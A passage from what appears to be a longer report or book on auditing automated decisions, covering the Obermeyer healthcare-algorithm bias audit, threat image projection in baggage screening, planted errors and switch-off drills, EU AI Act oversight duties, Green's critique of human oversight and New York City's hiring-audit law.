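The best example of an audit that led to a repair is that of the healthcare algorithm that treated past costs as a measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for a programme of extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. If equally ill patients had had the same chance of qualifying, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

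An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of illnesses.

Doctors did not correct much of the bias either, although the hospital gave them information about patients with above-average scores and asked them to consider enrolling those patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band would have produced 26.9%.

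After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then had the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This covers most of the steps of self-correction, but the last step is incomplete. The 84% figure comes from a test on the manufacturer's data. Obermeyer and colleagues still had to build the improvement into a later version, and the article does not report whether more sick patients received care as a result.

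### What an audit requires

| Audit | Data | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Defendants' records and the behaviour of those released | Court records | Machine learning and methods for missing outcomes |
| Healthcare algorithm (Obermeyer and colleagues) | Scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results | The algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective | Medicine and economics |
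| Judges' overrides (Angelova and colleagues) | Recommendations, decisions and later outcomes | Records of when judges overrode the algorithm | Methods for missing outcomes |

Getting access is often the hardest part of auditing an algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues note that large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary, so outsiders have to guess why a disparity arises. They avoided guessing by working with a hospital that had the data.

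The manufacturer already had data on millions of patients and could itself have compared how ill they were with their scores, but it made this comparison after outsiders had shown it the result. As with Fujitsu's fault log, having the information was not enough. Automated decisions are easier to audit than human ones, but an organisation benefits from this only if somebody does the audit.

### Planted errors

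An organisation that uses people to check its software can test whether they notice mistakes by planting some. Airports have done this for decades with a technique called threat image projection. Hofer and Schwaninger describe it in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. An X-ray machine occasionally adds an artificial image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the security officer does not react in time, a message says that they missed it. The officer also gets feedback after spotting a planted image or raising an alarm when no image was planted.

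Without planted images, an officer might work for years without seeing a bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The planted images make threats more common and give officers feedback they would otherwise lack. They also let managers measure how well officers detect threats. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, cites a study that used such data to show that detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. An airport could respond by shortening officers' turns at the screen.

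Individual scores are less reliable. An officer who catches 16 of 20 planted images scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With 400 images, the margin would be about 4 points. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining results before judging any officer.

The main burden is keeping the planted images fresh. Guidelines call for a library of at least 1,000, with 100 or more replaced each year. Britain regulates their use for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* claims benefits for vigilance and motivation, though QinetiQ has an interest in that claim because it supplies the service. Real bombs are so rare that it is almost impossible to measure whether the technique helps officers find them.

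Threat image projection tests baggage screening officers by inserting fake threats into X-ray images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the inserted images look artificial. An officer may therefore score well by spotting editing flaws rather than by recognising threats.

Researchers have begun to plant errors in the work of AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose work contained an obvious defect, a silent one or none. The study separately measures how carefully participants thought they had checked the work, what they did to check it, and whether they fixed the defect.

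*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen for reviewing an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A manager who relied on staff opinions of the screen would have been misled about whether it improved accuracy.

In the benefits office, the most useful planted claims would be like the porter's, where the data were complete and the rule was applied as written, but the result was unreasonable. Planting only typing errors would not test whether officers can spot this kind of fault. The office also has to send the planted claims through the routine route, since the porter's claim would never have reached the exceptions team. Even then, the test can cover only the kinds of fault the office has already thought of.

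### Manual practice and simulated cases

Bainbridge suggested regular manual work to maintain operators' skills, and there is some evidence from aviation on which skills need it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

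The study included only 16 pilots and did not test a practice programme. But it suggests that benefits officers should practise deciding what to ask a claimant and worry less about whether they can still do the arithmetic.

Manual practice leads to worse results when the software is better than the person. In the Danish colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 12.5 percentage points. A clinic that did 100 of every 1,000 examinations without AI might therefore find adenomas in 12 or 13 fewer patients, but it would learn how well its doctors work unaided.

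Another method is to have people record their own decision before they see the software's. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which this improved the way people used an algorithm's advice. Each case takes longer, but the client still benefits from the software. Either method becomes a formality if staff choose the easy cases for practice, or type in a quick guess because they expect to rely on the software's answer.

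New staff can practise on simulated cases without risk to clients. The office could take old claims with known answers, remove the outcome and let trainees ask for further evidence. Simulation has good evidence behind it in medicine. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook et al., 2011) combined 609 studies with about 35,000 trainees. Compared with no simulation training, simulation improved knowledge and skills by more than one standard deviation on average, and results for patients by about half a standard deviation.

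Most of that training concerned medical procedures, so the gains may be smaller for judging claims. The cases also need regular replacement, because the exercise would become a memory test if trainees passed them on to the next group or an office kept using cases from before delivery apps existed.

### Frontline work and switch-off drills

The Robodebt Commission recommended that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs. This mostly takes their time, and the hope is that they will see problems that don't show up in monthly totals. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2015) reports the closest good experiment. On average, performance got worse in hospitals randomly chosen for an 18-month programme in which senior managers observed frontline work, asked staff for ideas and helped to solve problems.

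Results were better where senior managers were responsible for ensuring that problems were solved, and where they dealt with easy problems first. Watching work is different from doing it, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from real rotation. It does suggest that a visit that identifies problems but leads to no repairs can be worse than no visit. To avoid this, an organisation can record what each executive found and what changed within three months.

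A switch-off drill tests whether an organisation can work without its software. Netflix does a version of this for its computers, using a program that shuts down some of its servers at random during working hours to check that its service keeps running. A benefits office also needs to test whether its staff can do their work when the software is off.

Suppose the office decides 1,200 claims a day and each of its six officers can decide 20 by hand. Once a quarter, the officers could spend a day on 120 randomly chosen claims while the software decides the same claims without showing them its answers. A senior officer would then investigate every disagreement. The drill would take six officer-days plus the time for the investigations. It would show how much of the work the office could do by hand in an emergency, in this case 10%, and whether the officers still know how to decide a claim. It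 would also catch some errors in the software.

There seems to be little evidence on whether such drills preserve skills. The Norwegian doctors who lost their AI tool showed no significant lasting decline, but that was a research trial with 13 people. At AccComp, a drill held while the old program was still available to consult would have shown what the accountants had forgotten.

Managers can easily make a drill meaningless by announcing it weeks ahead, holding it on a quiet day and letting staff leave the difficult claims until the system returns.

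### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide on benefits. As reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

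These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act has gaps that matter for these cases. It is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a fixed-rule benefits system, or income averaging as Robodebt did it, would probably fall outside it. Article 26 requires users to keep a system's logs for at least six months. The Horizon fault that put old amounts into new accounts recurred once a year, so an office that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of the previous occurrence. For most listed uses, developers may assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

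The Act also requires two people to separately verify matches from some biometric identification systems, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The second check is more useful if the person doing it has other evidence.

The European Commission's draft guidelines state that a high-risk system stays in that class if the person added to it cannot actually overturn its output. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether someone can. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers who have the final say. A participant pointed out that a public register of algorithms could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time or have to justify any disagreement in writing to quality-assurance staff. If accepting the advice takes a minute and rejecting it takes half an hour, a caseworker with a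 daily target has a strong reason to accept.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required oversight to be "meaningful". He thinks people mostly cannot provide the oversight that such rules require.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to evade, because an agency can have someone approve the output without thinking. Letting people overrule the system does not solve the problem, since they often misjudge when to follow an algorithm and when to overrule it. In London, police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias persists after training, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, although both are supposed to make oversight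 meaningful.

Green also objects on political grounds that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency blame the human overseers when the system fails. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

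The bail and healthcare studies of judges and doctors mostly support Green on individual decisions, but his critics have some good replies. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out conditions under which oversight could work: overseers need the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes similar but more practical recommendations. Training should include cases known to be wrong, and overruling the system should not harm anyone's career. Such lists help an organisation see what its oversight lacks, but they do not show that overseers who meet every condition will catch the errors.

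Another reply is that overseers need not approve every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who genuinely monitors a running system and can intervene may protect people better than someone who signs off each case with little thought. This fits the healthcare example, where doctors looking at one patient at a time corrected little of the bias that analysts found by looking at thousands.

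Green also measures oversight mainly by whether people improve individual decisions, which leaves out part of the value of oversight. An officer whose overrides are usually wrong may still be the only person to write down that the arrears rule is unfair. If someone reads the reasons for overrides and looks for patterns, one good reason in a hundred could lead to a better rule. Reading them takes time, but an office that ignores them has the harm from bad overrides without the chance to improve its rules.

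Most of the evidence on both sides comes from narrow settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight is mostly conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial tasks. Yet organisations already depend on human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

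### Evidence before adoption and audits afterwards

Green wants algorithms to be supervised. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification and evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval.

The demand for evidence about people and software together is sensible, because the software's accuracy alone may not show how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 10,000 tasks, that is a difference of 960 reviews.

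But approval before adoption cannot catch a model that drifts two years later, or an agency that cuts the number of reviewers once it has permission. Detecting these changes requires repeated checks, preferably by outsiders.

New York City's experience shows how a duty to hire outside auditors can fail. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. To find out how many should have published an audit, the city would first have to require every employer to declare which hiring software it uses.
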